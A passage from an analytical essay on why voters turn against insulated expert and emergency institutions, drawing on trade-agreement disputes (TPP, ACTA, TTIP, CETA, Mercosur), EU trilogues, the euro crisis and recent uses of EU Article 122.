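Populist leaders often replace experienced officials with novices, or leave their posts empty, when they could have appointed competent people who share their views. *Drain the Swamp* (Gratton and Lee, 2025), a Bocconi University working paper, tries to explain why voters would support this, a question the insurance model leaves out.

In the model, voters and officials both want an emergency policy when there is an emergency and not otherwise. Only experienced officials can detect threats, and voters may never see the evidence. Officials are more hawkish than voters, meaning a needless emergency policy bothers them less than a missed emergency does. Gratton and Lee suggest this is partly because officials' jobs are safer in a slump. Voters who object to an emergency policy can stop it only by purging the officials, which leaves the country with novices until they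 learn the work.

How much officials and voters disagree depends on how well the officials detect threats. Suppose there is an emergency in 40 per cent of periods and officials think missing one is five times as bad as a false alarm. They want to act whenever the chance of an emergency is above one in six. Voters, who think the two mistakes are equally bad, want action only when it is above one in two.

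If officials' assessments are right 90 per cent of the time and they find no threat, the chance of an emergency is only 7 per cent, and both officials and voters want to do nothing. If the assessments are right only 70 per cent of the time, the chance after the same finding is 22 per cent, which is high enough that officials want to act but voters do not. Voters know this, so when officials announce an emergency, voters cannot be sure that they have detected a threat.

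The country ends up in one of four regimes, depending on how competent the officials are, how much their experience is worth, and how likely the public is to see the evidence.

| Regime | What officials do | When voters purge them |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive democracy | Act only when they detect a threat | Never, because the prospect of a purge is enough |
| Technocracy | Act whether or not they detect a threat | Never, because their experience is too valuable to lose |
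| Informed populism | Act whether or not they detect a threat | When voters learn that there was no evidence |
| Preemptive populism | Sometimes act without detecting a threat | When voters learn that there was no evidence, and sometimes on suspicion alone |

Under preemptive populism, voters sometimes dismiss officials who were right. These voters are reacting sensibly to what they can see, even if an outside expert who had seen the evidence would think them foolish. Gratton and Lee identify four changes that can push a responsive democracy into populism: less competent officials, more hawkish officials, more frequent threats and less transparency. They think the 2008 financial crisis contributed in two of these ways, by making regulators look incompetent and further crises look more likely.

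They also consider protecting officials from dismissal, a remedy that many opponents of populism favour, and find that it can easily backfire. In a responsive democracy, officials keep to their mandate because they could be purged. If they are protected enough, they begin to declare emergencies without evidence, and the country becomes populist. Where voters already purge on suspicion, moderate protection makes purges more frequent, because voters try harder to keep control. Strong protection makes purges rare, but officials then always overstep, and voters keep trying to remove them and mostly fail. Protection reduces purges from the start only under informed populism, and even there officials continue to act without evidence.

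More transparency also has mixed effects. It reduces purges when voters act on suspicion, but increases them when voters wait for proof, because they find it more often. The safest reform in the model is to recruit officials whose attitude to risk is closer to that of voters. This never makes purges more frequent, as long as the recruits are no less competent or effective.

The model represents the whole electorate as a single voter. It can explain why a public turns against its officials, but it cannot show one part of the public turning against another, which would have to happen for a divider to split a coalition.

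### Mounk's dilemma

In *The Undemocratic Dilemma*, political scientist Yascha Mounk (2018) explains why removing insulation might not cure backlash, even if insulation causes it. He argues that many Western countries have drifted into "undemocratic liberalism", in which the state mostly respects people's rights but does a poor job of turning their views into policy. More than fifty countries gave their central banks greater independence in the 1990s. Of the 22 countries that were democracies in 1930, eight let courts strike down laws at the time, and 21 do now.

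Mounk thinks most insulated institutions arose in response to real problems, though some critics believe that elites built them to serve themselves, in which case voters would lose little by abolishing them. The United States created the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, because existing institutions were not controlling pollution, and someone with technical knowledge still has to inspect power plants and regulate banks. Mounk concludes that democracies face danger either way. If they return power to the people, government may perform worse and so lose support, and minorities may lose protection, but keeping the insulated institutions makes a populist revolt more likely.

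Mounk also blames legislatures that listen too much to donors and lobbyists. Spending on lobbying in the United States doubled between 2000 and 2015, to more than $3.2 billion. The dilemma does not apply to this part of the problem, because a country could reduce the influence of money without losing any expertise. The dilemma is also milder where a legislature can set more of the rules itself and supervise an agency more closely. It is most severe in international agreements such as the Paris climate accord, where voters have almost no influence over the negotiations but countries acting alone would achieve little.

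Mounk assumes that good performance will earn insulated bodies some support. Gratton and Edenhofer's model calls this into question. In their model, experts who raise total welfare can still lose power, because a group that does badly under them gains nothing from the higher total. If they are right, the second horn of Mounk's dilemma is more serious than he thought, since even excellent performance may not prevent the revolt.

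### Where the predictions differ

These theories are easier to compare when applied to the same event. Suppose an independent health agency closes a country's ports to keep out a disease, and thousands of dockworkers lose their wages.

Zürn's theory predicts that the dockworkers will be less angry if parliament can reopen the ports by a simple vote, even if it never does, because their anger depends on whether they believe politics could change the decision. The theory also predicts more anger after a visible closure than after years of equally harmful decisions that nobody noticed.

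Gratton and Edenhofer would look at who loses out in the next emergency. If it closes the banks or the airports instead of the ports, the dockworkers may decide that the agency treats everyone fairly over the years. If emergencies always close the ports, the dockworkers will want to abolish the agency, and will do so once they belong to a majority that expects to last. The insurance theory also predicts, as the others do not, that a majority unsure of re-election is more likely to have created the agency than one that felt secure.

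In Gratton and Lee's model, voters' response to the closure depends on the evidence behind it. If the agency publishes evidence of a real threat, voters will keep the officials despite the lost wages. If the published evidence shows no real threat, voters may replace the officials with novices. Neither Zürn nor the insurance model gives voters a reason to prefer inexperienced officials to experienced ones who share their views.

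Mounk's distinctive prediction is that public anger will return with a new target if the dockworkers win and parliament abolishes the agency but then handles the next outbreak badly. Discontent would also persist in a country that had never created such an agency, if shipowners paid for its politicians' campaigns.

These predictions are hard to separate statistically, because a crisis tends to make unelected bodies more visible, concentrate losses and damage trust in experts at the same time.

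## The record of trade agreements and closed EU lawmaking

The speeches, votes and concessions in a particular dispute sometimes show what opponents wanted and whether their opposition eased after officials opened the process. The record of the 2015 American fight over fast track is unusually full.

### Who could read the Pacific agreement

When the TPP talks began in 2009, the governments promised one another to show their proposals only to officials and to members of their domestic trade advisory systems. The US trade office defended the promise in USTR's *Transparency and the Trans-Pacific Partnership*, on the ground that negotiators need "candor, creativity, and mutual trust". By the spring of 2015 the terms of access were roughly these:

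| Reader | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Members of Congress | The full negotiating text, in a secure room, without taking notes away or discussing the details in public |
| Their personal aides | The same text, if they had a security clearance and the member was present |
| Official trade advisers | American proposals, but not those of the other countries |
| Everyone else | Official summaries and leaks |

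Earlier terms had been stricter. Sander Levin of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the House Ways and Means Committee, said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Congressional Role in Trade Policy* (2015) that only a couple of years before, the trade office had refused to show any member the bracketed text, a draft that sets out the positions of the different countries. In the summer of 2013 the office began bringing single chapters to members who asked, but it barred their aides and did not allow notes, according to *Hatch Bill Would Revive Controversial 2002 Fast Track Mechanism* (2015), an analysis by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned against the bill. During the NAFTA talks, the group adds, members could read the whole draft in the Capitol and got a new version after every round.

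Members of Congress kept complaining after their complaints had won these concessions. Levin accepted that some negotiations need closed doors and was not convinced that trade was different. He objected that officials told reporters about details the public would like, such as a tariff's end date, while critics who had read the text could not quote it in reply. He thought the environment chapter was weak because of its verbs, "but I, presumably, can't tell you what those verbs are". He also doubted that members were seeing everything, since negotiators had discussed a labour plan with Vietnam for months without showing Congress any text of it. Partial access seems to have made his grievance more specific than it could otherwise have been.

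### Complaints about process and complaints about policy

Public Citizen's main objection was that negotiators would, by its reading, have initialled and locked an agreement's text 30 days before the president had to publish it, which was 60 days before signing. The group also thought Congress would never manage to take an agreement off fast track, because both trade committees and then both chambers had to act within 60 days. Under the 1988 law, either committee could have taken an agreement off fast track without the other. A new procedure for the Senate alone would in practice need 60 votes, although 51 senators could defeat the agreement itself.

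Levin called these provisions "unusable", which overstated the limits on Congress's powers in general. In 2008 the House changed its own rules to take an agreement with Colombia off fast track, as the Congressional Research Service records, and neither chamber voted on the agreement during that Congress. But this route depends on the majority party's leaders, and the Senate has no easy equivalent.

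Other opponents thought earlier publication would settle little. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015), a digital-rights group, repeated Public Citizen's points about late publication and doubted that the bill's new transparency officer could do much. It also objected that nothing in the bill required negotiators to protect fair use, the American right to reuse some copyrighted material without permission. The group argued that discussion of rules about where companies store personal data "cannot take place in the secret enclaves of a trade negotiation". It wanted such subjects out of trade talks altogether.

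Conservative opponents of the TPP had their own account of who was shaping it in closed talks. *Trade Promotion Authority* (Jasper, 2015), an article in the magazine The New American, described the Obama administration drafting the agreement with corporations, banks, labour unions and environmental groups. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, complained in a letter quoted by his Senate office that corporations were helping to write the agreement while the people who would suffer from it "have been shut out". Since neither could point to a public record of the talks, each could claim that his own adversaries were involved.

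Jeff Sessions, a Republican senator from Alabama, asked Obama five questions in a letter that the Washington Examiner printed. Two were about authority: whether a new commission could change the agreement after Congress approved it, and whether China could join without another vote. The other three were about trade deficits, jobs and wages, and visas for foreign workers.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, is harder to classify. He favoured free trade, had written an article supporting fast track with Paul Ryan, the chairman of Ways and Means, and voted for the bill in May. A month later he turned against it and explained why in the Cruz campaign's *TPA in this Congress has become enmeshed in corrupt Washington backroom deal-making* (2015). He suspected that Republican leaders had promised to save the Export-Import Bank, a federal lender that he considered corporate welfare, in exchange for votes.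 WikiLeaks had also published drafts of another trade agreement that contained provisions on immigration. Cruz framed his objections as procedural, but his conditions for voting yes were that Congress let the bank expire and keep immigration law out of trade agreements. Gratton and Edenhofer's model predicts this kind of behaviour, in which a group objects to the procedure but will drop the objection if it gets the policy it wants.

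Joe Manchin comes closest to being a purely procedural objector, because he said in the Congressional Record (2015) that he might support the TPP if he could have some input into it. But in the same exchange he said that West Virginia had lost 31,000 manufacturing jobs since NAFTA and that he would not risk one more. He would therefore have had grounds to vote against the TPP even if the administration had published the draft.

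### The replies from supporters

At an April 2015 hearing, one supporter of the bill agreed that trade agreements had been "too secretive" and presented the bill as the remedy (House Ways and Means Committee, 2016). Members of Congress had needed the trade office's permission to read drafts. The bill made access a legal right and added the 60-day publication rule. Obama was less sympathetic to the complaint, telling reporters that the idea of a secret deal was the one "that gets on my nerves the most", according to The Nation's *Two Senate Dems Challenge Obama*. In a fact sheet, his trade office, USTR, counted nearly 1,700 congressional briefings on the TPP, but that count does not show whether the briefings changed anyone's position.

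Supporters also pointed to the committees' mock markups. The Congressional Research Service (2005) wrote that the implementing bill takes its final form in these sessions, with the concerns of Congress included. However, a mock markup deals with the American law that carries out an agreement and cannot alter the agreement itself, which other governments have by then accepted.

Members who wanted to change an agreement had to threaten it earlier, and Levin had seen this work. In the House Ways and Means Committee Democrats' *Levin Trade Speech* (2015), he recalled that after Democrats won the House in 2006, they refused to consider four finished agreements, with Peru, Panama, Colombia and South Korea. The Bush administration gave way and added enforceable labour and environmental standards. In 2010 the Obama administration went back to South Korea for better terms on cars, at the urging of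 Levin, his Republican counterpart, Ford and the car workers' union. Levin credited this with winning the agreement broad support in both parties. The South Korean agreement is the clearest American case of opponents calming down after they got a say, but they also got better terms on cars, so nobody can tell whether a say alone would have been enough.

Manchin and Elizabeth Warren relied on a different precedent, the draft Free Trade Area of the Americas agreement that George W. Bush's administration had published in 2001. Manchin told the Senate that publication "didn't squelch the deal". He was right that Bush later won fast track, although by Public Citizen's account it passed the House by a single vote. The trade area was never created, because the governments disagreed over farm subsidies and patents. The precedent therefore supports only the claim that a president can publish a draft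 and still win fast track.

### The votes of 2015 and the published text

The Senate combined fast track with a programme of aid for workers who lose their jobs to trade, which many Democrats wanted. The Congressional Research Service gives the votes:

| Date | Chamber | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Senate | Fast track and worker aid together | Passed, 62–37 |
| 12 June | House | Fast track | Passed, 219–211 |
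| 12 June | House | Worker aid | Failed, 126–302 |
| 18 June | House | Fast track alone | Passed, 218–206 |
| 24 June | Senate | Fast track alone | Passed, 60–38 |

On 12 June the House had to approve both the aid and fast track for the bill to pass. Most House Democrats voted against the aid to block fast track. Republican leaders then attached fast track to an unrelated bill and held the vote again without the aid. Unlike the trade agreements it would cover, the fast-track bill was open to amendment. Senators submitted 213 amendments, voted on eight and adopted three, one of which was the basic text of the bill.

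Public Citizen later wrote in *Fast Track* that "procedural gimmicks" had carried the bill by one vote, and that anger over this helped ensure the TPP never had a majority in Congress. The final margins were 12 votes in the House and 22 in the Senate, though supporters got exactly the 60 Senate votes they needed to end debate. No roll call exists to test the second claim, because Obama never submitted the TPP to Congress, and the group was describing its own success.

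The administration published the agreement's full text in November 2015. Sessions said it "confirms our fears", according to The New American. In a speech in the Congressional Record, a senator read out clauses about the agreement's commission as proof of open-ended global governance, and objected to the word "collective" in a passage on climate. These critics had opposed the agreement before they could cite it in public. Publication gave them text to quote, but their statements don't show how it affected people who were undecided.

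### What Sanders and Trump took from the dispute

Bernie Sanders first objected to the procedure. In April 2015, his Senate office announced that he had used a Senate rule to stop the committee meeting on the fast-track bill, and that he had said Congress and the public deserved a chance to learn what the agreement contained. As a presidential candidate, he talked less about access to the agreement's text. According to his campaign's *Sanders Contrasts Record with Clinton on 'Disastrous' Trade Deals* (2016), he told steelworkers in Iowa that corporate America had written the trade agreements for its own benefit, then turned immediately to closed factories and lost jobs. In Michigan, the radio reporter Rick Pluta (2016) heard him explain that he was not against trade deals, only against how both parties had negotiated them. He cited the jobs that Detroit, Flint and Vermont had lost.

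In these speeches the complaint about process explains the complaint about jobs: the agreements hurt workers because the wrong people wrote them. A voter who agreed with Sanders did not have to choose between the two. He won the Michigan primary, and The Nation's *Bernie Sanders Wins in Michigan Thanks to Trade Policy* credited his trade message, but the result doesn't show whether the complaint about process or the one about jobs won him votes.

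Donald Trump put less emphasis on the process. In his main trade speech of the campaign, published in Fortune's *Read the Full Transcript of Donald Trump's Jobs Speech* (2016), he mentioned neither fast track nor the secrecy of the talks. He did say that the TPP would create a commission whose decisions "the American people can't veto", that the rich had rigged the system, and that Hillary Clinton would make a token change to the pact and "ram it through". The rest of the speech was mostly about factories, wages, currency and China. He promised seven steps, all within a president's power, such as replacing negotiators and imposing tariffs under existing laws, and none would have given Congress or the public a larger part in writing an agreement.

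Trump withdrew from the TPP on his first Monday in office. In the White House's *Withdrawal of the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership Negotiations and Agreement* (2017), he cited the financial well-being of American workers and a preference for dealing with one country at a time. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal. Sanders welcomed it, although he had spent two years demanding a larger role for Congress.

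### ACTA and the transatlantic talks

In early 2015, Sanders and five other senators cited the European Union as a model of openness in trade talks in the Senate Budget Committee's *New Detailed Chart From Sanders & Others Shows Lack of Transparency*. At the time, however, Europeans were signing a petition against the EU's own talks with the United States. The EU had become more open partly because of an earlier defeat.

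That defeat was over the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty against fake goods and online piracy that the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries had negotiated in private. In March 2010 the European Parliament demanded the documents by 633 votes to 13. The governments released a draft the next month and the final text before the end of the year, and for about a year few people outside the specialist groups took much notice. On 26 January 2012, the EU and 22 of its member states signed. Kader Arif, the member of the Parliament in charge of the treaty, resigned from that role that day and called the procedure a "masquerade". Large crowds protested in Poland, and its prime minister suspended ratification about a week after the signing. Demonstrations spread across Europe in February. In July the Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions,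 the first time it had used its new power to reject a trade agreement.

The protests thus came more than a year after publication. Publishing the text had not calmed people, but it probably had not provoked them either. A more likely trigger was the American campaign against two online piracy bills, during which Wikipedia blacked out its site for a day the week before the signing. The earlier secrecy did have a delayed effect. Some protesters attacked a plan to disconnect repeat infringers from the internet, which had appeared in leaked drafts but not in the final treaty. People who had learned about ACTA from leaks had little reason to trust officials who said the worst parts were gone.

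The Commission tried to be more open with the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), which it began negotiating with the United States in 2013. The negotiating directives were secret at first but soon leaked. The member states published them in October 2014, and from January 2015 the Commission posted its own proposals online, which the American side never did. The drafts that combined both sides' positions stayed in reading rooms. Germany opened one in February 2016 for members of its national parliament, who could read the drafts on a computer for two hours at a time, under supervision and without their phones. They could take handwritten notes but not copy out passages. Three months later Greenpeace published 248 pages of the same material. Cecilia Malmström, the EU's trade commissioner, called the reaction a storm in a teacup because the pages mostly recorded opening positions.

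Opposition grew while the Commission was becoming more open about the negotiations. In the EU's own Eurobarometer surveys, support for a transatlantic agreement fell from 58 per cent in late 2014 to 53 per cent a year later, still a majority. In October 2015, at least 150,000 people marched against it in Berlin. The marchers mainly opposed American food standards and tribunals in which foreign companies could sue governments. Campaigners could cite the published proposals in detail when criticising the tribunals, and they could point to the leaks and the reading rooms to argue that the unpublished parts must be worse.

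In 2014 a group called Stop TTIP asked the Commission to register a European citizens' initiative against TTIP and the EU's agreement with Canada. Such an initiative obliges the Commission to consider a proposal if it gathers a million signatures from at least seven countries. The Commission refused, arguing that a mandate to negotiate was only a preparatory step between institutions, and that citizens could ask it to propose legal acts but not to refrain from proposing them. The organisers collected signatures anyway and had more than three million by October 2015. In *Efler v Commission* (2017), the EU's General Court annulled the refusal because it saw no reason why citizens should have to wait until an agreement was finished before they could start a debate about it. The ruling came too late to help the organisers, about six months after the EU had signed the Canada agreement and Trump's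 election had frozen TTIP.

### A regional veto and how the EU avoided the next one

The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) with Canada had been public since September 2014. The Commission believed the EU could conclude it alone, but in July 2016, under pressure from national governments, it agreed to treat CETA as a mixed agreement. Belgium's constitution requires its regional parliaments to approve such treaties. On 14 October the parliament of Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, voted against it. Belgium could not sign, and the EU had to call off its summit with Canada.

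The Walloons objected to CETA's investor tribunals and to competition for their farmers. After two weeks of talks, they got a joint statement on how the EU and Canada would interpret the agreement, and a promise that Belgium would ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the tribunals were lawful. The text of the agreement stayed the same. The Walloon parliament then approved the signature by 58 votes to 5.

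As with South Korea, the opponents had the power to stop the agreement and used it to bargain. This time they settled for clarifications and a court case, which suggests that they valued being able to force an answer for its own sake. The Walloon government may also have been tired of being blamed for humiliating the EU. Supporters of the EU's trade policy reacted less calmly, taking the episode as proof that one region should never again be able to hold up the whole Union.

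In a 2017 opinion on an agreement with Singapore, the Court of Justice found that the EU could conclude nearly all of a modern trade deal alone, and that investor tribunals were among the few parts that required the member states' participation. The Commission then began to leave those parts out or put them in a separate treaty. In September 2025 it split the Mercosur deal this way, so that the trade part needed only a qualified majority of governments and the consent of the European Parliament.

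In January 2026 EU governments approved signing the EU–Mercosur agreement over the objections of France, Poland, Austria, Ireland and Hungary, and the two sides signed it on 17 January. Four days later the Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement was compatible with the EU treaties, including whether splitting the deal was lawful. The Court had taken almost twenty months to give the opinion Belgium requested on CETA. The Commission decided not to wait and chose to apply the trade part provisionally from 1 May 2026, before the Parliament had given its consent.

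Splitting the agreement removed the national vetoes, but opponents took their case to the European Parliament and the Court, and the split gave them a new complaint about procedure. The farmers who drove their tractors to Brussels and Strasbourg were worried about South American beef. But the vote was decided by a margin of ten, so the procedural complaint may have made the difference if it persuaded even a few members who would have accepted the beef imports.

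### What happens in a trilogue

Trilogues settle most EU laws, whereas trade agreements are rare. The negotiators work from a four-column document that sets out the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position, the Council's position and the compromise. If the Commission wants companies to keep certain records for twelve months, the Parliament six and the Council twenty-four, the fourth column stays empty until the negotiators agree on a number, such as nine. Staff settle the easier lines in technical meetings. The Parliament's rapporteur and a representative of the government that holds the Council's presidency lead the political bargaining over the rest, often late at night. Citizens can look up the first three columns, but the law takes shape in the fourth.

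Emily O'Reilly, the EU Ombudsman, investigated trilogues in 2015 and 2016. She accepted that negotiators need some privacy while they bargain. In non-binding recommendations, she asked the institutions to publish the dates and general agendas of trilogues, the names of the decision-makers and their initial positions, and to release the four-column documents as soon as possible after the talks ended.

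Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, asked to see the fourth column while talks were still going on. The Parliament withheld it from two documents, arguing that disclosure would expose negotiators to public pressure and make compromise harder. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the General Court annulled the refusal. It held that no general presumption of secrecy covers the fourth column, because trilogues are part of lawmaking, which citizens must be able to follow. An institution can still withhold a particular document if it explains how disclosure would seriously harm that negotiation, but the prospect of people expressing opinions does not count as harm.

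The practice has changed less than the law. The Parliament's negotiators must now report back to their committee after each trilogue, and people who request a four-column document have a strong claim to it. But someone has to request it, and the negotiators may finish before the institution answers, since it has fifteen working days to respond and can take fifteen more.

Few people seem to have become angrier or calmer as a result. Trilogues are more closed than the TTIP talks were in 2015 and produce far more law, yet hardly anyone has marched against them. This suggests that secrecy alone does not cause a backlash. Zürn's theory allows for this, because he expects anger only when people notice a decision and dislike it. The EU's copyright directive of 2019 met both conditions. Shortly before the final vote, tens of thousands of people demonstrated against it, mainly because they feared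 that websites would have to filter user uploads. The Parliament then voted 317 to 312 against allowing amendments to the trilogue text, and several members said afterwards that they had pressed the wrong button. The vote gave the protesters a grievance about procedure as well.

### Agreements that passed quietly

ACTA, TTIP, CETA and the TPP are famous because people fought over them, so they are a poor sample for judging whether secrecy causes revolt. All four were negotiated in secret, but so were many agreements that hardly anyone remembers.

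The EU negotiated its agreement with Japan, a much larger economy than Canada, more secretly than TTIP. The member states kept the negotiating directives secret until September 2017, two months after the leaders had announced a deal in principle. The European Parliament approved the agreement in December 2018 by 474 votes to 152, with little protest. In the United States, Congress had used fast track for fourteen free trade agreements by 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House passed the one with Australia in 2004 by 314 votes to 109. Congress passed the USMCA under the fast-track law that Levin and Public Citizen had fought, by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate, after House Democrats had obtained stronger labour rules.

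The trade agreements that drew little protest differ from the notorious ones mainly in their content and the partner involved. The Japanese agreement left out investor tribunals, and few Europeans worried about Japanese food. This suggests that policy was the main source of opposition, but it doesn't rule out a role for secrecy. Secrecy might greatly harm an agreement that people already suspect without harming one they like. Testing this would require disliked agreements that governments had negotiated in the open, and there are almost none.

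TTIP came closest to an openly negotiated trade agreement, at least on the European side after January 2015, and opposition to it grew. But the Commission made the talks more open because people were already attacking them. Officials rarely publish drafts of an agreement that nobody has complained about, so openness and protest would tend to appear together even if openness had no effect on protest.

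## The record of emergency decisions in the euro crisis and the pandemic

In the euro crisis and the pandemic, governments bypassed ordinary consent mainly because they thought they had no time for it. Finance ministers facing a bank run may have only a weekend to act, whereas negotiators spent years on the trade agreements that drew protests and could have consulted more people without losing much. Lack of time is also the usual reason for wanting an AI emergency procedure.

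### How lenders set the terms for Greece

By the spring of 2010, private investors would lend to Greece only at rates it could not afford, and it had to repay a bond of more than €8 billion on 19 May. Early that month, the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend it €110 billion. Officials from the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF, a group soon known as the troika, negotiated the conditions with the Greek government and wrote them into a memorandum that set deadlines for spending cuts, tax rises and changes to pensions and labour law. The Eurogroup, an informal meeting of the euro countries' finance ministers that published no minutes, then decided whether to accept the result.

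Greece received its bailout loans in instalments. Before each one, the troika checked the government's progress and could ask for further measures if the government had missed its targets. The terms therefore kept changing, and the government usually negotiated them while it was running out of cash.

National parliaments had very unequal influence over this process. The Greek parliament approved the first package on 6 May 2010 by 172 votes to 121. Its members could have refused, but Greece would then probably have defaulted within two weeks. The lenders' parliaments had more freedom. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2011 that the government needed the consent of the parliament's budget committee before it guaranteed new loans. In Slovakia, a poorer country than Greece, the parliament voted in October 2011 against enlarging the euro countries' rescue fund, and the government fell. Two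 days later the parliament approved the enlargement in exchange for early elections.

The Cypriot parliament did change the terms of its country's bailout. In March 2013 the Eurogroup and the Cypriot government agreed on a levy on all bank deposits, including small, state-insured ones. Parliament rejected it, with 36 members against, 19 abstaining and none in favour. Within a week, a new deal protected most savers by sparing deposits of up to €100,000, but imposed much larger losses on big depositors at the two largest banks. Members did not vote on these losses because the deal treated them as part of a bank restructuring under a law that parliament had just passed.

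### Greece in 2015

In January 2015 Syriza, a left-wing party that had promised to end the memoranda, won the Greek election. It formed a government with a small right-wing party, with which it agreed on little except opposition to the lenders. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, told Le Figaro that there could be no democratic choice against the European treaties. The new prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, negotiated for five months, but the talks broke down in late June. The ECB stopped increasing its emergency lending to Greek banks, and the government closed the banks and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the lenders' latest terms in a referendum.

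Eight days later Tsipras accepted terms that were in several ways stricter. The alternative was probably to leave the euro, which most Greeks did not want. In August the parliament approved a third programme of up to €86 billion by 222 votes to 64, and opposition parties made up for the votes of Syriza's rebels. Tsipras then called another election and won it. The party that the rebels had founded to keep opposing the bailout got less than 3 per cent of the vote and no seats.

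The lenders had a democratic argument of their own. A Greek referendum could not oblige Slovak or German taxpayers to lend money, and their governments also had to answer to voters. But no election covered everyone whom the decision affected. Peter Mair had expected that people who could not change a policy would either give up opposing it or turn against the EU itself. Greece in the autumn of 2015 looked more like the first: turnout fell to 57 per cent, and most of those who voted chose parties that had accepted the programme. (Trust in the EU had fallen steeply in the countries that took bailouts.)

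### White on emergency rule, and the cost of delay

Jonathan White, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, argued in *Politics of Last Resort* (2019) that the EU had made a habit of emergency politics, in which leaders depart from normal practice and justify it by citing an exceptional and urgent threat. He thinks the EU is especially prone to this because no single body has the authority to handle a crisis. Leaders therefore improvise through informal groups such as the Eurogroup, which voters struggle to hold responsible.

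He argues that this invites a populist revolt. In his account, leaders who call a measure necessary imply there is nothing to debate, so people who dislike it have little reason to argue about its merits and instead attack the leaders' right to decide what is necessary. That gives an opening to politicians who promise to restore the people's will. If they win, they inherit the same methods and can declare emergencies of their own.

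In Germany, Chancellor Angela Merkel had called her euro policy *alternativlos* ("without alternative"), and in 2013 a group of economists and journalists who opposed the bailouts named their new party Alternative for Germany. It won 4.7 per cent of the vote that year, narrowly missing entry to parliament. Its large gains came after 2015, when it campaigned mainly against immigration, so the euro rescues explain its founding better than its success.

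Defenders of the rescues reply that delay would have done more harm. In May 2010 the euro area had no fund for lending to a member in trouble, and losses from a Greek default could have spread through banks elsewhere. IMF staff admitted in 2013 that the first programme had serious failures and that writing off some debt earlier would have been better for Greece. They also thought that postponing the write-off had given the rest of the euro area time to build defences. The ECB had more success in July 2012, when its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. No parliament voted on this. Spain's borrowing costs fell from over 7 per cent to about 5 by the end of the year, and the ECB never bought any bonds under the scheme it set up to back the promise.

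This is a good argument for what ministers did in the first weeks, but a much weaker one for the rest of the eight years Greece spent in the programmes, when there was plenty of time to debate pensions or wages. The lenders were partly responsible for the deadline that led Greek banks to close in 2015, because they had set the date the second programme expired. The time gained from the first loans mostly benefited other countries and their banks, while Greece bore most of the cost.

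### Article 122, defence loans and Russian money

One of the first rescue funds of 2010 was legally based on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article's first paragraph lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" on a proposal from the Commission, particularly if products such as energy become scarce. Its second paragraph allows financial help for a country in severe difficulty because of a natural disaster or an exceptional event beyond its control. The Council decides by qualified majority, so no single government can block a measure, and the European Parliament has no vote. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, counts five regulations based on the article in the twelve years before 2022 and six, mostly about energy, in 2022 and 2023.

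In 2025 the Commission proposed using Article 122 for Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a €150 billion loan programme for buying weapons. The Parliament had just endorsed the wider rearmament plan by 419 votes to 204 (Eunews, 2025), but its legal affairs committee agreed unanimously that Article 122 was the wrong legal basis. Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, warned in a letter quoted by the European Business Review that the shortcut risked "undermining democratic legitimacy". Thomas reports in *EU Officials Ignore Legal Warning On Defence Loans* that senior national officials agreed to "take note" of her letter and "move on". The Council adopted SAFE on 27 May.

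The Parliament sued in August. The Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), a note by the Council's lawyers, sets out the Parliament's two arguments, that SAFE is industrial policy, which the Parliament and the Council should have adopted together, and that the Council did not adequately explain its choice of Article 122. The Parliament also asked the Court to keep the loans in force if the Parliament won. Sixteen members led by Gomart, Bellamy and colleagues (2025) complained separately about the loss of scrutiny, and fifteen of them belonged to the same political group as the Commission's president. The Parliament and these members objected to the procedure, since they wanted the money spent.

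The Court had not ruled by late May 2026, when the defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, repeated to Eunews (2026) that Article 122 was the only suitable legal basis. Clémence Chieze, writing for Finabel, a research body for Europe's armies, expects the Court to uphold SAFE but worries that emergency procedures are becoming normal. If the Parliament wins, the Commission will have to propose a new law, but by then much of the lending will be hard to reconsider. The EU completed the first round in October 2026 by approving a €5.4 billion loan to Hungary, according to Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary's €5.4bn defence loan* (2026).

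The second dispute is about whether to remove a national veto. In 2022 the EU froze the reserves that Russia's central bank held in Europe, using sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have released the money by refusing a single renewal. On 12 December 2025 the Council used Article 122 to keep it frozen by qualified majority instead. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called this "unlawful" and said Brussels was crossing the Rubicon.

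Kreilinger reports that Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta accepted the measure but said it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Belgium had the most to lose because most of the assets are at Euroclear, a Belgian clearing house. Euroclear also has about €17 billion in Russia, and Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear what would happen to that money if Russian lawsuits against the company succeeded.

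The regulation describes the freeze as temporary but sets no end date. The freeze ends only once Russia has stopped the war and paid reparations, the risk to Europe's economy has passed, and a qualified majority has voted to end it. The Commission must complete its first annual review by 31 December 2026. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is still foreign policy, for which the treaties require unanimity, even if it is labelled economic policy. A defender can answer that one government might otherwise have returned a huge sum to a country at war with the EU's neighbour, with serious effects on Europe's economy. However, the EU had known about the renewal problem for more than three years, which weakens the case for calling it an emergency.

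In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Berkeley law professors Chachko and Linos would accept far-reaching emergency measures only if they have broad support across political camps, do not fall unfairly on vulnerable groups and expire after a set time. SAFE does well on the first and last conditions, since the Parliament's majority supports it and the loans are available only until 2030. The asset freeze has broad support but no expiry date, and the governments that objected were the ones losing their veto.

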